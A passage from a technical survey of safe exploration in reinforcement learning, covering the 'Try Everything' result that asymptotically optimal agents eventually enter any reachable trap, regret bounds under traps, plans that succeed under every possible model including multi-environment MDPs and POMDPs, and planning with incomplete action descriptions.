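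Cohen and colleagues extend this to sequences of actions of any length and call the result the "Try Everything" lemma. It applies to any situation that keeps recurring and that a program could recognise, and to any course of action that a program could specify. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow that course from that situation for any given number of steps.

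### Either it happens or it becomes inaccessible

The theorem follows directly from the lemma. Let E be any event, such as the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call E accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting k steps, would cause E with probability at least ε. The value of ε can be any positive number but must be the same each time.

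By the lemma, the agent takes that course of action again and again. The chance that E has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks to zero as n grows. If each attempt carries a 1% risk, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. With probability 1, then, E either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly optimal agent the conclusion is slightly looser: E either happens or stops being accessible from situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

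If the agent's destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it became unable to cause its own destruction. For example, an autopilot that cannot crash the aircraft is probably no longer flying it. The mathematics does not require this interpretation, though. Destruction would also become inaccessible if someone fenced off every danger, and Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself.

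"Destruction" is deliberately left undefined because the theorem holds for every event, good or bad, including events nobody has thought of.

Agents that meet the standard exist in theory. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with a non-random policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least for computable discounting schemes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then constructed an agent, Inq, that succeeds by exploring at random, more often when it expects to learn more. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved a related guarantee for an agent that repeatedly picks a model at random from its belief and acts for a while as if that model were true. They warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore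 every trap "because they might contain hidden treasure".

In the 2020 paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have had to find out.

### How the usual guarantees avoid traps

The usual regret guarantees rely on assumptions that either rule out traps or leave them out of the regret calculation. The clearest example of their effect is an agent that takes the fatal action on the first of 1,000 steps in Kosoy's environment and then does as well as it can.

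| Assumption | Regret after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| The agent can get back to work after losing 5 steps | 5 |
| Someone resets the agent after every 10 steps | 10 |
| Only losses compared with the best available from the agent's current position count | 1 |

#### Every state is within reach of every other

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how easily an agent can recover from a mistake by what they call the diameter of an MDP:

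D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

The diameter D of an environment is the longest average time an agent needs to get from one state to another, using the policy that is fastest on average for each pair of states. If the diameter is 50, an agent in a bad state can reach any better one in an average of 50 steps or fewer.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a set of all the MDPs that fit its observations well enough. It picks the one with the highest achievable reward, follows the best policy for that MDP for a while, and then updates the set. It earns a high reward if its optimism is justified, and otherwise learns something that makes it less optimistic. At the two bridges, an algorithm of this kind would pick a bridge and assume it was sound.

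For an MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But the bound is also proportional to the diameter, D. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ at 0.05, it guarantees an average loss of no more than about 0.11 per step after 100 billion steps. With a diameter of 100, the limit is 1.1, which is no guarantee because the agent cannot lose more than 1 per step. The agent would need more than a hundred times as many steps to bring the limit back down to 0.11.

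A trap makes D infinite, because no policy leads out of it. The bound then says only that regret is less than infinity, however long the agent runs. An infinite upper bound does not by itself show that regret will be high, since a better proof might remove D from the formula. But Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For suitable values of S, A, D and T, and for any algorithm, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least

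0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

If T equals D · S · A, this comes to 0.015T. With 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 1,000, any algorithm can lose at least 1,500 units of reward over the first 100,000 steps. With a diameter of a million, it can lose at least 1.5 million over the first 100 million steps. The longer the way back, the longer the agent can keep losing a fixed share of the reward. Kosoy's pair is the extreme case, in which the agent can keep losing it forever.

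An infinite diameter does not always mean danger. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A designer might list a wall with a hole in the middle as a possible state, although no player can create one from a solid wall. The agent can never reach this state, which makes the diameter infinite but also means the state can't hurt the agent.

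An unreachable state can still mislead an optimistic algorithm, which assigns high rewards to that state and keeps trying to get there. Fruit and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that rules out a transition after enough failed attempts. Its regret depends only on the diameter of the part of the environment that the agent can move around in. They still have to assume that the agent can return to its starting point from every state it can reach, so their method doesn't handle states that the agent can't get out of.

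*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that a bound based on the diameter "may be vacuous". For an agent with a single goal, it replaces the diameter with a measure based only on the time needed to reach the goal. The agent can then permanently leave a place on the way to the goal without making the measure infinite, but the measure is still infinite if the agent can get stuck before reaching the goal.

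Leike and colleagues use a broader condition that does not require a fixed set of states. They call an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a long time and then switches to the best policy can expect almost as much reward from then on as an agent that followed the best policy all along. Under this condition and some mild assumptions about discounting, they prove that an asymptotically optimal agent's regret grows more slowly than time. They note that without recoverability, worst-case regret grows linearly.

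#### Someone resets the agent

In episodic learning, the agent goes back to its starting state after each episode, whatever happened in it. Over 1,000 episodes of the two-bridge problem, an agent that fell into the pit in the first episode would have a regret of 10 and could cross safely in the other 999.

This assumption suits a video game or a simulator. Kosoy considers it unacceptable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery if no simulation captures every relevant detail of the real task. Kosoy also notes that algorithms designed for low regret in this setting eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is sensible if a trap ruins only one episode, but it makes these algorithms a poor choice for a task that nobody can restart.

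#### Counting only from where the agent has landed

The remaining approach changes the definition of regret rather than the environment. At each step, it compares the agent with a policy that starts from the agent's current position, so losses that follow inevitably from an earlier mistake do not count. Asymptotic optimality works this way, and Plaut and colleagues point out that it counts an agent in Hell as a success.

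Jaksch and colleagues show how far the two kinds of regret can diverge even without a trap. If the discount factor is 0, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret compared with the best policy from each position it reaches, but it may never move to the states with the highest rewards. Regret measured from the agent's current position can still help judge how well it has learned, but low regret of this kind does not mean that the agent avoided disaster.

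### Objections

Many of the computable environments in Cohen and colleagues' theorem are absurd. Few people would think that a button might bring eternal bliss on the hundredth press after doing nothing on the first 99. If the agent could rule out such environments in advance, it would not have to keep pressing the button.

This objection limits the theorem but does not affect the swapped-action argument, which needs only two environments with two states each. In a small class of environments, an agent may be able to learn all it needs from a single try and so avoid endless repetition, but that try may be fatal. Lattimore and Hutter choose the wide class because they want results for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, and they take it as a working hypothesis that the universe is computable. The class is far too wide for an engineer who knows a good deal about a particular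 machine.

There is also the technical objection that no program can meet the standard. Lattimore and Hutter show this with an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something other than what its program would choose, and 0 otherwise. If a computer can run the agent, it can also run this environment, where the agent never receives any reward. Cohen and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that a small change to the argument also covers programs that choose at random, so Inq is not computable in the full class. The theorem therefore does not predict what will happen to any real machine, and is better read as a warning to designers that a program closer to this ideal would have to take more of the risks the ideal demands.

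Another objection is that real agents do not live forever. The theorem gives no timetable, so an agent that explores less and less often might well finish a ten-year job before its exploration leads to disaster. A finite life offers less protection in Heaven or Hell, where an agent using the best compromise loses 24% of the total reward whether it has 10 steps or 10 million.

An agent that cares less about the distant future still has an infinite life. The theorem holds for any discounting scheme that keeps the total finite, including the usual constant discount factor. Even an agent that looks only a few hundred steps ahead must keep exploring forever to become optimal in every computable environment. Looking further ahead makes the standard harder to meet. For one scheme in which the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent with a non-random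 policy can meet even the weak version.

A short horizon can also lead an agent into a trap that it knows about. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards is worth 1, while a reward of 0.05 at every step forever is worth only 0.5. The agent would choose the trap, even though the alternative would earn a total of 50 over 1,000 steps. More generally, Leike and colleagues point out that when an agent cannot recover from its mistakes, even the best discounted policy for the true environment can have linear regret.

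The most important objection is that real agents seldom start from nothing. A person does not need to jump off a roof to find out whether people can fly, and a single reliable fact, such as "action a is safe", would be enough to solve Kosoy's problem. This is true, but the agent's safety then comes from prior knowledge rather than from trial and error. Kosoy agrees that the problem cannot be solved without prior knowledge, and adds that this knowledge exists for any task a person can already do, so the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm.

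An agent with prior knowledge can also lose its guarantee of eventually finding the best policy in every environment. If it weighs its models by probability, it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their theorem, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a badly chosen prior can keep such an agent from exploring even when it should. Designers can supply knowledge in advance, as a list of possible models or a set of probabilities, or they can let the agent ask a mentor as it goes along.

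## Plans that succeed under every possible model

In the two-bridge example, an agent can be certain of reaching the far side only if it tests first and then crosses the sound bridge. This plan works whichever possible model is true, so the agent doesn't need to know how probable each one is.

Safra and Tennenholtz named this problem Planning while Learning in 1994. In their version, an action taken in a given state always has the same result under any one possible model. The agent can see its current state and tries to reach any one of a given set of goal states. They call a conditional plan satisfactory if it reaches the goal under every model on a finite list.

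One motivating example is a trauma unit. The doctor has a list of injuries the patient may have, and the effect of each treatment depends on the injury. The doctor has to stabilize the patient while learning about the injury from how the patient responds. Another example is a journey through hostile territory by one-way routes, with a map that is unclear about where a few of the routes end.

### A test that the agent can undo

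Safra and Tennenholtz illustrate the problem with two possible models, E1 and E2. Under E1, only action *a* leads to the goal, but under E2 the same action leads to a state from which the agent can never reach the goal. If action *b* leads to the goal under E2 and to such a dead end under E1, this is the problem of the two bridges without a test. No single plan works under both models, even though each model has a plan that works.

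Now add an action *c* whose result looks different under the two models, and an action *d* that reverses *c* under either of them.

| Action | Result under E1 | Result under E2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, from the start | Goal | Trap |
| *b*, from the start | Trap | Goal |
| *c*, from the start | State X | State Y |
| *d*, from X or Y | Start | Start |

The agent takes *c* and learns which model is true by seeing whether it is in X or Y. It then takes *d* to return to the start and finishes with *a* or *b*. This plan reaches the goal in three steps under both models.

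The plan needs action *d* as well as *c*. Without *d*, the agent could not get back from X and Y, so it would know which model was true but could no longer use the action that leads to the goal. A test must leave the agent where it can still reach the goal under every model the result has not ruled out, though the test does not have to be fully reversible.

The agent also needs to learn only what its goal requires. If two injuries call for the same treatment, the doctor doesn't have to find out which one the patient has. Safra and Tennenholtz contrast this with research on learning the complete structure of an unknown machine, which usually assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other. Their agent may have to leave some questions open because the experiments that would answer them are too dangerous.

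### How long a plan needs to be

If a satisfactory plan exists, then one exists that takes at most s · t steps, where s is the number of possible models and t is the number of states. The proof relies on the agent's list of remaining models never growing.

Suppose a plan makes the agent take t actions in a row without ruling out a model. Counting its starting state, the agent has been in t + 1 states. Only t different states exist, so it must have been in one of them twice, and it knew no more the second time than the first. The designer can therefore cut the actions between the two visits. After all such cuts, every stretch without learning is shorter than t steps. There are at most s such stretches, because the agent can rule out at most s − 1 of the s models, since the true one always remains.

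With five possible injuries and 40 observable conditions, for example, the doctor would never need more than 200 actions. The example with E1 and E2 has five states and a limit of ten steps, although three are enough.

A 200-step plan for five models fits in a table of at most 1,000 entries. Without chance, the plan produces exactly one history under each model, so there are at most five histories of 200 steps each. If each step could have two results, the full tree would have 2²⁰⁰ branches, but the plan only has to cover the five or fewer that can occur.

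The table also makes the plan easy to verify. A computer runs the plan under each model and checks whether it reaches the goal. This takes polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the plan fails, the computer can report the model and the step at which it failed, and the designer can try again. Safra and Tennenholtz recommend that a person propose plans ahead of time and a program verify them.

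### Why finding a plan is hard

Finding a satisfactory plan is much harder than checking one. Safra and Tennenholtz prove that even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, such as "v₁ or not v₂ or v₃". The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a planning problem that has a satisfactory plan only if all the clauses can be true together.

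The agent first passes through one state for each variable, where it gives that variable the value 0 (false) or 1 (true). Each variable has two possible models, one for each value. For example, if the true model is "v₃ is 0", the agent goes straight to the goal if it chooses 1 for v₃ and moves on if it chooses 0. An agent that has given every variable a value without reaching the goal therefore knows that the true model agrees with one of its choices, but not which one.

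The agent then passes through one state for each clause. Each clause has three variables, and seven of the eight combinations of their values make it true. The agent has to pick one of those seven, and it falls into a trap if its pick contradicts the true model. Since the true model might concern any of the variables, the agent is safe only if every pick agrees with all the values it chose earlier. This is possible only if those values satisfy all the clauses.

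A satisfiability problem with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a planning problem with 252 states, nine actions and 100 possible models. No plan for it needs more than 250 steps, and a computer could check one almost instantly. But there are about a million billion ways to assign true or false to the variables, and every known method can take impossibly long on the hardest problems of this kind. With only one possible model, the task would be to find a route through 252 states, which is easy.

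Plans can remain easy to check even when the number of observable states is much larger. A doctor who takes 30 yes-or-no readings could see about a billion combinations. Safra and Tennenholtz show that a compact plan still exists and that a computer can still check it quickly if some satisfactory plan has a reasonable number of steps and the list of models is short.

### Changing rules and a second agent

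Safra and Tennenholtz also consider actions that change the dynamics. For example, a vehicle that takes one route may alert an enemy, who then closes other routes. The argument for the limit of s · t steps no longer works in this case, because the agent may be in the same place with the same knowledge but face different rules. A computer can still check a plan quickly if the number of steps is reasonable.

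The framework also extends to two agents, each with its own goal and starting position, neither of which the other knows. For example, a commander sends out two forces at 5 a.m. that must reach their destinations by 9 p.m., and each force's movements may affect what the other can do. The commander needs a master plan with instructions for every destination each force might have, and the instructions must work whatever the other force is doing. As long as there are not too many possible goals, starting positions and models, a reasonably short master plan can be written compactly and checked quickly. The same holds if one agent may break down on the way and the other still has to succeed.

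### When outcomes are also random

Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, study planning when actions have random outcomes. A multi-environment MDP is a list of ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The dynamics are fixed, and the agent needs one policy that does well in all of the MDPs. Their example is designing a treatment for two groups of patients who respond differently, when no diagnosis can tell the groups apart in advance.

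When outcomes depend on chance, a plan may be unable to succeed in every case. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate the possible standards for success with two card games. In the first, someone has removed one card from a pack of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, then has one guess at which card is missing. A player who waits until they have seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, can't guess wrong. One of those cards might never turn up, but the probability of that is zero. Such a strategy succeeds almost surely, which in a multi-environment MDP means that it reaches the goal with probability 1 in every environment.

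In the second game, someone has added a duplicate of one card to the pack. No draw can rule out any possibility, because every card is in the pack whichever one has a duplicate. The player can only count how often each card comes up and guess the most frequent. Success is limit-sure, meaning that more draws bring its probability as close to 1 as the player likes, but never to exactly 1.

Raskin and Sankur calculate how many observations are enough to tell two models apart. If a certain result has probability d₁ under one model and d₂ under the other, the chance of a wrong guess is at most ε after

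K = 2 ln(1/ε) / (d₂ − d₁)²

observations. Suppose a pack has only three cards, two of one type and one of the other. The player will draw the first type with probability 2/3 or 1/3, so 83 draws are enough for 99% confidence and 125 for 99.9%. If the two probabilities differed by only one percentage point, the formula would give about 92,000 draws for 99% confidence.

The agent can learn in this way only if it can keep repeating the observation without getting stuck under either model. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) describes a version of the three-card game in which the player must guess after a single draw. The best policy is to guess the type drawn, which is right two times in three whichever type has the extra card. Similarly, if a test of the bridges were right 90% of the time, independently on each run, an agent that could keep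 repeating it would be limit-sure to cross safely, but one that could run it only once would face a 10% risk.

#### Succeeding without learning first

For two possible models, Raskin and Sankur give a fast method for finding an almost-sure policy if there is one. It first discards every state where, under at least one model still possible there, the agent could not be almost sure of reaching the goal. It also discards every action that might lead to such a state. If the agent can still reach the goal under each model using only the remaining states and actions, it can alternate between the best policy for the first model and the best policy for the second, following each for a while.

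Suppose a door has two buttons. One opens the door on half of all presses and the other does nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it alternates between them, the chance that the door is still closed after 20 presses is 1 in 1,024 under both models, and it falls towards zero with further presses. The agent doesn't need to work out which button works to open the door. Alternating is safe because the method has already removed every action that could lead into a trap, so following the wrong policy only wastes time.

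### What chance adds to the difficulty

With more than two models, an observation may rule out some but leave several, so the agent then faces a smaller problem of the same kind. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) proves that deciding whether an almost-sure policy exists is PSPACE-complete when there can be any number of models. The hardness proof shows why chance makes the problem worse.

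The statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" corresponds to a planning problem in which chance sets x, the agent sees the result, and then the agent sets y. Each of the two clauses has its own possible model, and the agent reaches the goal only if the true model's clause holds. The agent succeeds under both models by setting y to the opposite of x. To succeed with probability 1, a policy has to work for every possible chance outcome. If chance sets 30 variables, the agent may meet about a billion histories under a single model, whereas without chance there would be only one. The short table that made Safra and Tennenholtz's plans easy to check may therefore no longer exist.

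Policies can also need a lot of memory. In another construction by van der Vegt and colleagues, there are 2n possible models, arranged in n pairs. The agent first makes n random moves, each of which rules out one model from a different pair. It then has n guesses at the true model. Since n models are left, it must not waste a guess on one it has already ruled out, so it has to remember which model is left in every pair. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is more than a billion with 60 models.

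Even so, the problem is easier than planning with hidden states in general, because an agent that has ruled out a model never has to consider it again. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this by first solving the problem for each smaller set of models that an observation could leave. The computer has to store only one chain of shrinking sets at a time, and the chain can't be longer than the list of models. This keeps memory use reasonable, though the computer has to repeat many calculations. The researchers also built a faster program that stores more of its results. In their tests, it beat a solver designed for general hidden-state problems on almost every example.

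*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) extends the result for almost-sure success to more complicated goals, such as returning to a charging station repeatedly. Chatterjee and colleagues show that limit-sure success is no harder to decide. The results for the simple goal of reaching a target compare as follows.

| What the agent doesn't know | Deciding whether almost-sure success is possible | Deciding whether limit-sure success is possible |
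|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one known model, visible state) | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Which of a fixed number of models is true | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Which of any number of models is true | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The state, in a general POMDP | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

An EXPTIME-complete problem provably takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. No program can solve every case of an undecidable problem correctly, however long it runs.

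### Worst case and known odds

Bordais and Raskin compare two readings of the problem. Under the universal reading, the agent must do well whichever model is true. Under the prior reading, it knows each model's probability and must do well on average.

Bordais and Raskin prove that when the aim is certain success, the exact probabilities of the models don't matter as long as none is zero, because a policy that can fail under one model can't succeed every time overall. The same reasoning limits how often a policy that almost always succeeds overall can fail under any one model. Suppose the least likely model has a probability of 1% and a policy fails 0.1% of the time overall. Even if all of those failures occurred under that model, the policy would still succeed there 90% of the time.

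When certain success is impossible, the two readings differ, but a simple relation connects them. Let V_m(π) be the chance that policy π succeeds if model m is true, and let b(m) be the probability of m under belief b. If policies may involve random choices, then

best worst-case chance = min over b of max over π of Σ_m b(m) V_m(π).

The best chance of success an agent can guarantee equals its best average chance under the least favourable belief. Without the test, an agent at the two bridges that picks the likelier bridge has a chance of p or 1 − p of getting across, whichever is larger. This chance is lowest, at one half, when p is 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its bridge has a chance of one half under both models, so it can guarantee that chance without knowing p. With the test, the chance of getting across is 1 under every belief, including the least favourable one.

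Because of this relation, programs that handle known odds can also solve the worst-case problem. Bordais and Raskin use it to approximate the worst-case chance with much less memory than the method of Chatterjee and colleagues needed. But a policy that is best for the least favourable belief may not be a good worst-case policy. When p is 0.5, always crossing by the left bridge and choosing a bridge by coin toss both succeed half the time on average. If the right bridge is the sound one, however, always crossing by the left never succeeds, so a good worst-case policy needs the coin toss.

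### When the state is hidden as well

Sometimes an agent is unsure both which model is true and which state it is in. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of protecting an endangered bird species when experts disagree about how its population behaves. Nobody can observe the population fully, and there may be no reason to trust one expert more than another. Each expert's account becomes one POMDP, and the aim is to find a single policy that maximises expected reward under the least favourable account. The experts must score outcomes on the same scale, or one who uses large numbers will have too much influence on the policy.

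Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, prove that finding the best worst-case reward over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. With n possible models, the agent never needs to choose at random among more than n fixed policies. They also give an example in which the best guarantee comes from actions that are not the best choice under any model. The best action is *b* from one possible starting state and *a* from the other, and choosing between these two at random guarantees an average reward of 0.5. Choosing at random between two other actions, *c* and *d*, guarantees 0.75.

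Brice and colleagues tested a new program against the earlier one by Bovy and colleagues, with a limit of one hour per problem. On a robot navigation problem with 48 states, two possible starting states and two steps to plan, the new program took 0.02 seconds and the earlier one took 304. The advantage was much smaller on some other problems, including one where the new program took 19 seconds and the earlier one took 43. The largest problem the new program solved had 574 states, 35 possible starting states and five steps, and took 13 minutes.

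Planning further ahead still takes much more time. Increasing the navigation problem from two steps to six raised the planning time from 0.02 seconds to 15 minutes, and the longest plan the program found had seven steps. Exact guarantees of this kind are therefore practical only for short tasks, or for tasks that a designer can divide into short stages.

The problem is easier when neither actions nor observations involve chance after the start. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a computer can then check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even when the state is hidden. This is because a random choice among several such models can be treated as a single model of the same kind, whose hidden state includes which model is true. An optimal policy for this combined model has a compact description, and the agent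 needs to mix at most as many of these policies as there are models. The result extends Safra and Tennenholtz's result about checking plans to agents that cannot see their state.

In other cases, a little uncertainty about the model makes an easy problem hard. Bovy and colleagues consider an agent whose sensor gives a different signal in every state, but which doesn't know which signal belongs to which state. If the agent knew the assignment of signals to states, the problem would be an ordinary MDP and easy to solve, but when it has only a list of possible assignments, finding the best worst-case reward is PSPACE-hard.

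### What the guarantee leaves out

Often no plan works under every model. In the bridge example, no plan does so without the test, and in Kosoy's pair of environments, none does because the first action may already be fatal. The designer then has to make a change, such as adding a test, choosing a less ambitious goal or accepting failure under some models. Safra and Tennenholtz note that their results also hold if the plan has to succeed under only a given share of the models, such as 90%. Every model counts equally toward that share, however likely it is, so the plan might still fail under the most likely one.

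The guarantee also covers only the models on the list. If both bridges are rotten but the list has no model in which both are, an agent that inspects the left one and finds it rotten will conclude that the right one is sound, cross it, and fall into the pit.

Adding "both bridges are rotten" to the list would prevent this mistake, but then no plan would be certain to reach the far side. The designer would have to settle for a goal such as "cross if a bridge is sound, and otherwise stay home", and the agent would need to inspect both bridges. A longer list is more likely to include the true model, but it is less likely that any plan works under every model on it. The method ignores probabilities, so a far-fetched model can rule out a plan as easily as a likely model can.

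Requiring a plan to succeed under every possible model also doesn't account for the size of the payoff. If the test lowered the agent's payoff by 5 instead of 1, testing and crossing would leave it with 5, less than the 6 it would get by staying home. Every plan certain to reach the far side would still include the test. A designer who cares about the payoff has to compare rewards as well, for instance by looking for the plan with the best worst-case reward.

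Finally, the list of possible models can become too long to write down. Safra and Tennenholtz's limits grow slowly with the number of models, but that number can grow very fast with the number of things the agent doesn't know. Ten independent yes-or-no questions about the effects of actions give 1,024 possible models. Safra and Tennenholtz's methods therefore suit a machine with a few possible faults better than one in which every action has some uncertain effect.

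## Planning with incomplete descriptions of actions

The designer can mark the doubtful parts of each action's description. The planner then calculates which of those doubts could make a particular plan fail, without listing every possible model or checking them one by one.

Descriptions of actions are often incomplete. Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, give the example of a modular printer in which each module accepts only certain paper sizes, but the documentation is incomplete. Gaps also arise when an expert teaches a program a task and forgets to mention something.

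Planners of this kind use STRIPS, a notation from 1971 that describes an action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before the action can work) and its effects (the facts it makes true or false). In the incomplete version, the designer also lists possible preconditions and possible effects, and the planner assumes there are no others.

### Three actions and 32 models

Weber and Bryce illustrate this with three actions labeled only with letters. To make the example concrete, suppose an agent has to collect a parcel from behind a closed gate. It has a token, and the light is on.

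| Action | Needs | May also need | Certain effects | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the token to the guard | Token, light | Open gate | None | Gate opens; guard keeps the token |
| Put the token in the slot | Token | Nothing | Gate opens; token is gone | Light goes out |
| Collect the parcel | Open gate | Light | Agent has the parcel | None |

Each of the five unknowns doubles the number of possible models, so there are 2⁵, or 32. The largest problems in Weber and Bryce's experiments had up to 10,000 unknowns. With 10,000 unknowns, the number of possible models is more than 3,000 digits long.

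Most of these models differ in ways that do not matter to a given plan. If the agent puts its token in the slot and collects the parcel, it does not matter what the guard would have done. This plan depends on only two of the five unknowns, and it fails only if putting the token in the slot turns off the light and collecting the parcel requires light.

### Ranking plans by their risks

Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, proposed a quick way to compare plans. They assume that action descriptions are correct but may be incomplete. The designer can add statements such as "this action has no other preconditions" or "this action never closes the gate". They define a risk as any point where an omission could make the plan fail.

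A plan can carry two main kinds of risk. An action may have an unlisted precondition, or it may undo something that a later action or the goal needs. If no plan works according to the description, the planner can also consider plans that rely on an omission. Needing an effect that the description doesn't list is then also a risk, as is including an action whose listed precondition appears to be false.

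The planner finds the risks by working backwards from the goal and tracking the facts that earlier steps must supply. At each action it checks whether the action could undo one of those facts and whether the designer has listed all its preconditions. It needs only one pass, so its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the plan and the number of facts in the description. Garland and Lesh prove that a plan with no risks cannot fail if their assumptions hold.

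An agent can compare different orders of actions by counting the risks in each. Suppose it has to print a letter, which needs paper in the printer, and open a window. If it prints first, opening the window might ruin the letter. If it opens the window first, the wind might blow the paper out of the printer, and printing might close the window again. Either action could also have an unlisted precondition, so printing first has three risks and opening the window first has four.

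The method can also favour a longer plan. In another of Garland and Lesh's examples, a four-action plan relies at the end on a fact that was true at the start, and any of the first three actions might undo it. Adding an action that restores the fact just before the agent needs it reduces these three risks to one. The added action might itself have an unlisted precondition, which adds one risk, so the total falls from seven to six.

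Garland and Lesh tested the method on randomly generated problems. They hid some preconditions and effects from the planner, then checked its plans against the complete description. In one experiment, each plan used the same seven actions in a different order. In the other, each plan had ten steps, with a choice of two similar actions at every step. The planner had no information about which descriptions were complete.

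| Experiment | Number of plans | Success rate of all plans | Success rate of the tenth with the fewest risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | 195,254 | 76.7% | 87.6% |
| Choice of actions | 341,469 | 74.7% | 85.4% |

Generating two plans and choosing the one with fewer risks raised the success rate from about 75% to about 80%. This gain applies to descriptions that are already mostly right, because Garland and Lesh designed the problems so that 65% to 85% of plans would succeed. They had first tried standard planning problems, but even small omissions in those descriptions made almost every plan fail.

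### Counting the models in which a plan fails

Counting separate risks can miss how gaps in the action descriptions combine. In the parcel example, the slot putting out the light does harm only if collecting the parcel also needs light. Weber and Bryce's planner, DeFault, accounts for such combinations by recording at each step the models in which the plan would already have failed.

DeFault first assumes that every possible helpful effect occurs and that no possible precondition or harmful effect is real. A plan that fails even under these most favourable assumptions would fail under every possible model. For plans that pass this test, DeFault builds up a formula that describes the failures. Suppose the agent plans to show its token to the guard, put it in the slot and then collect the parcel.

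| Step | New way for the plan to fail | Models in which it has failed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show the token | This works only if the gate is already open | 16 of 32 |
| Put the token in the slot | The guard has kept the token | 24 of 32 |
| Collect the parcel | The slot has put out the light, and collecting needs light | 26 of 32 |

The plan that skips the guard fails in only 8 of the 32 models, so it is much better.

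Exact counting can take too long when there are many unknowns. DeFault can instead count the sets of gaps that are each just enough to make the plan fail. The plan that includes the guard has three such sets, two of which contain only one gap. The plan that skips the guard has one set, with two gaps. A rough version of DeFault counts only the gaps that would make the plan fail on their own.

Weber and Bryce's experiments used problems about chemical reactions in cells, a modular printer, bartering for goods and collecting treasure on a grid with bridges. A bridge might have a troll under it that would take all the treasure the agent had collected. The rough version's plan worked in more models than an optimistic planner's plan 629 times, and in fewer 155 times. The rough version did about as well as exact counting.

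Because of the extra care, the rough version of DeFault found plans for only 1,075 problems within the limits on time and memory, compared with 1,751 for the optimistic planner, which ignored the gaps. The count also does not reflect how likely each model is.

### What the agent learns by acting

Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, uses these plans and learns from the results. If anything changes after an action, Goalie concludes that the action worked. It can then rule out any possible precondition that did not hold at the time and identify which possible effects are real. If nothing changes, either the action failed or it worked without any visible effect.

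Showing the token to the guard would reduce the 32 models as follows.

| What the agent sees | Models left |
|---|---|
| The gate opens and the agent still has the token | 4 |
| The gate opens and the guard keeps the token | 4 |
| The gate stays closed and the guard keeps the token | 4 |
| Nothing changes | 20 |

If the gate opens, the agent is certain to get the parcel, because the light is still on. If the guard keeps the token and the gate stays closed, the agent is in a trap. If nothing changes, it can still use the slot.

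An agent that shows its token first and adapts to what it sees fails in 9 of the 32 models, while one that goes straight to the slot fails in 8. Although the guard's response is informative, it isn't worth the risk of losing the token.

Goalie follows its plan until it can infer that the next action will fail or that an earlier one has failed. It then makes a new plan using what it has learned. In the experiments, Goalie usually had fewer failures and replanned less often with DeFault's plans than with optimistic ones, and it took fewer actions on tasks that needed around 100. But on the slower problems, optimistic planning could be up to ten times faster overall.

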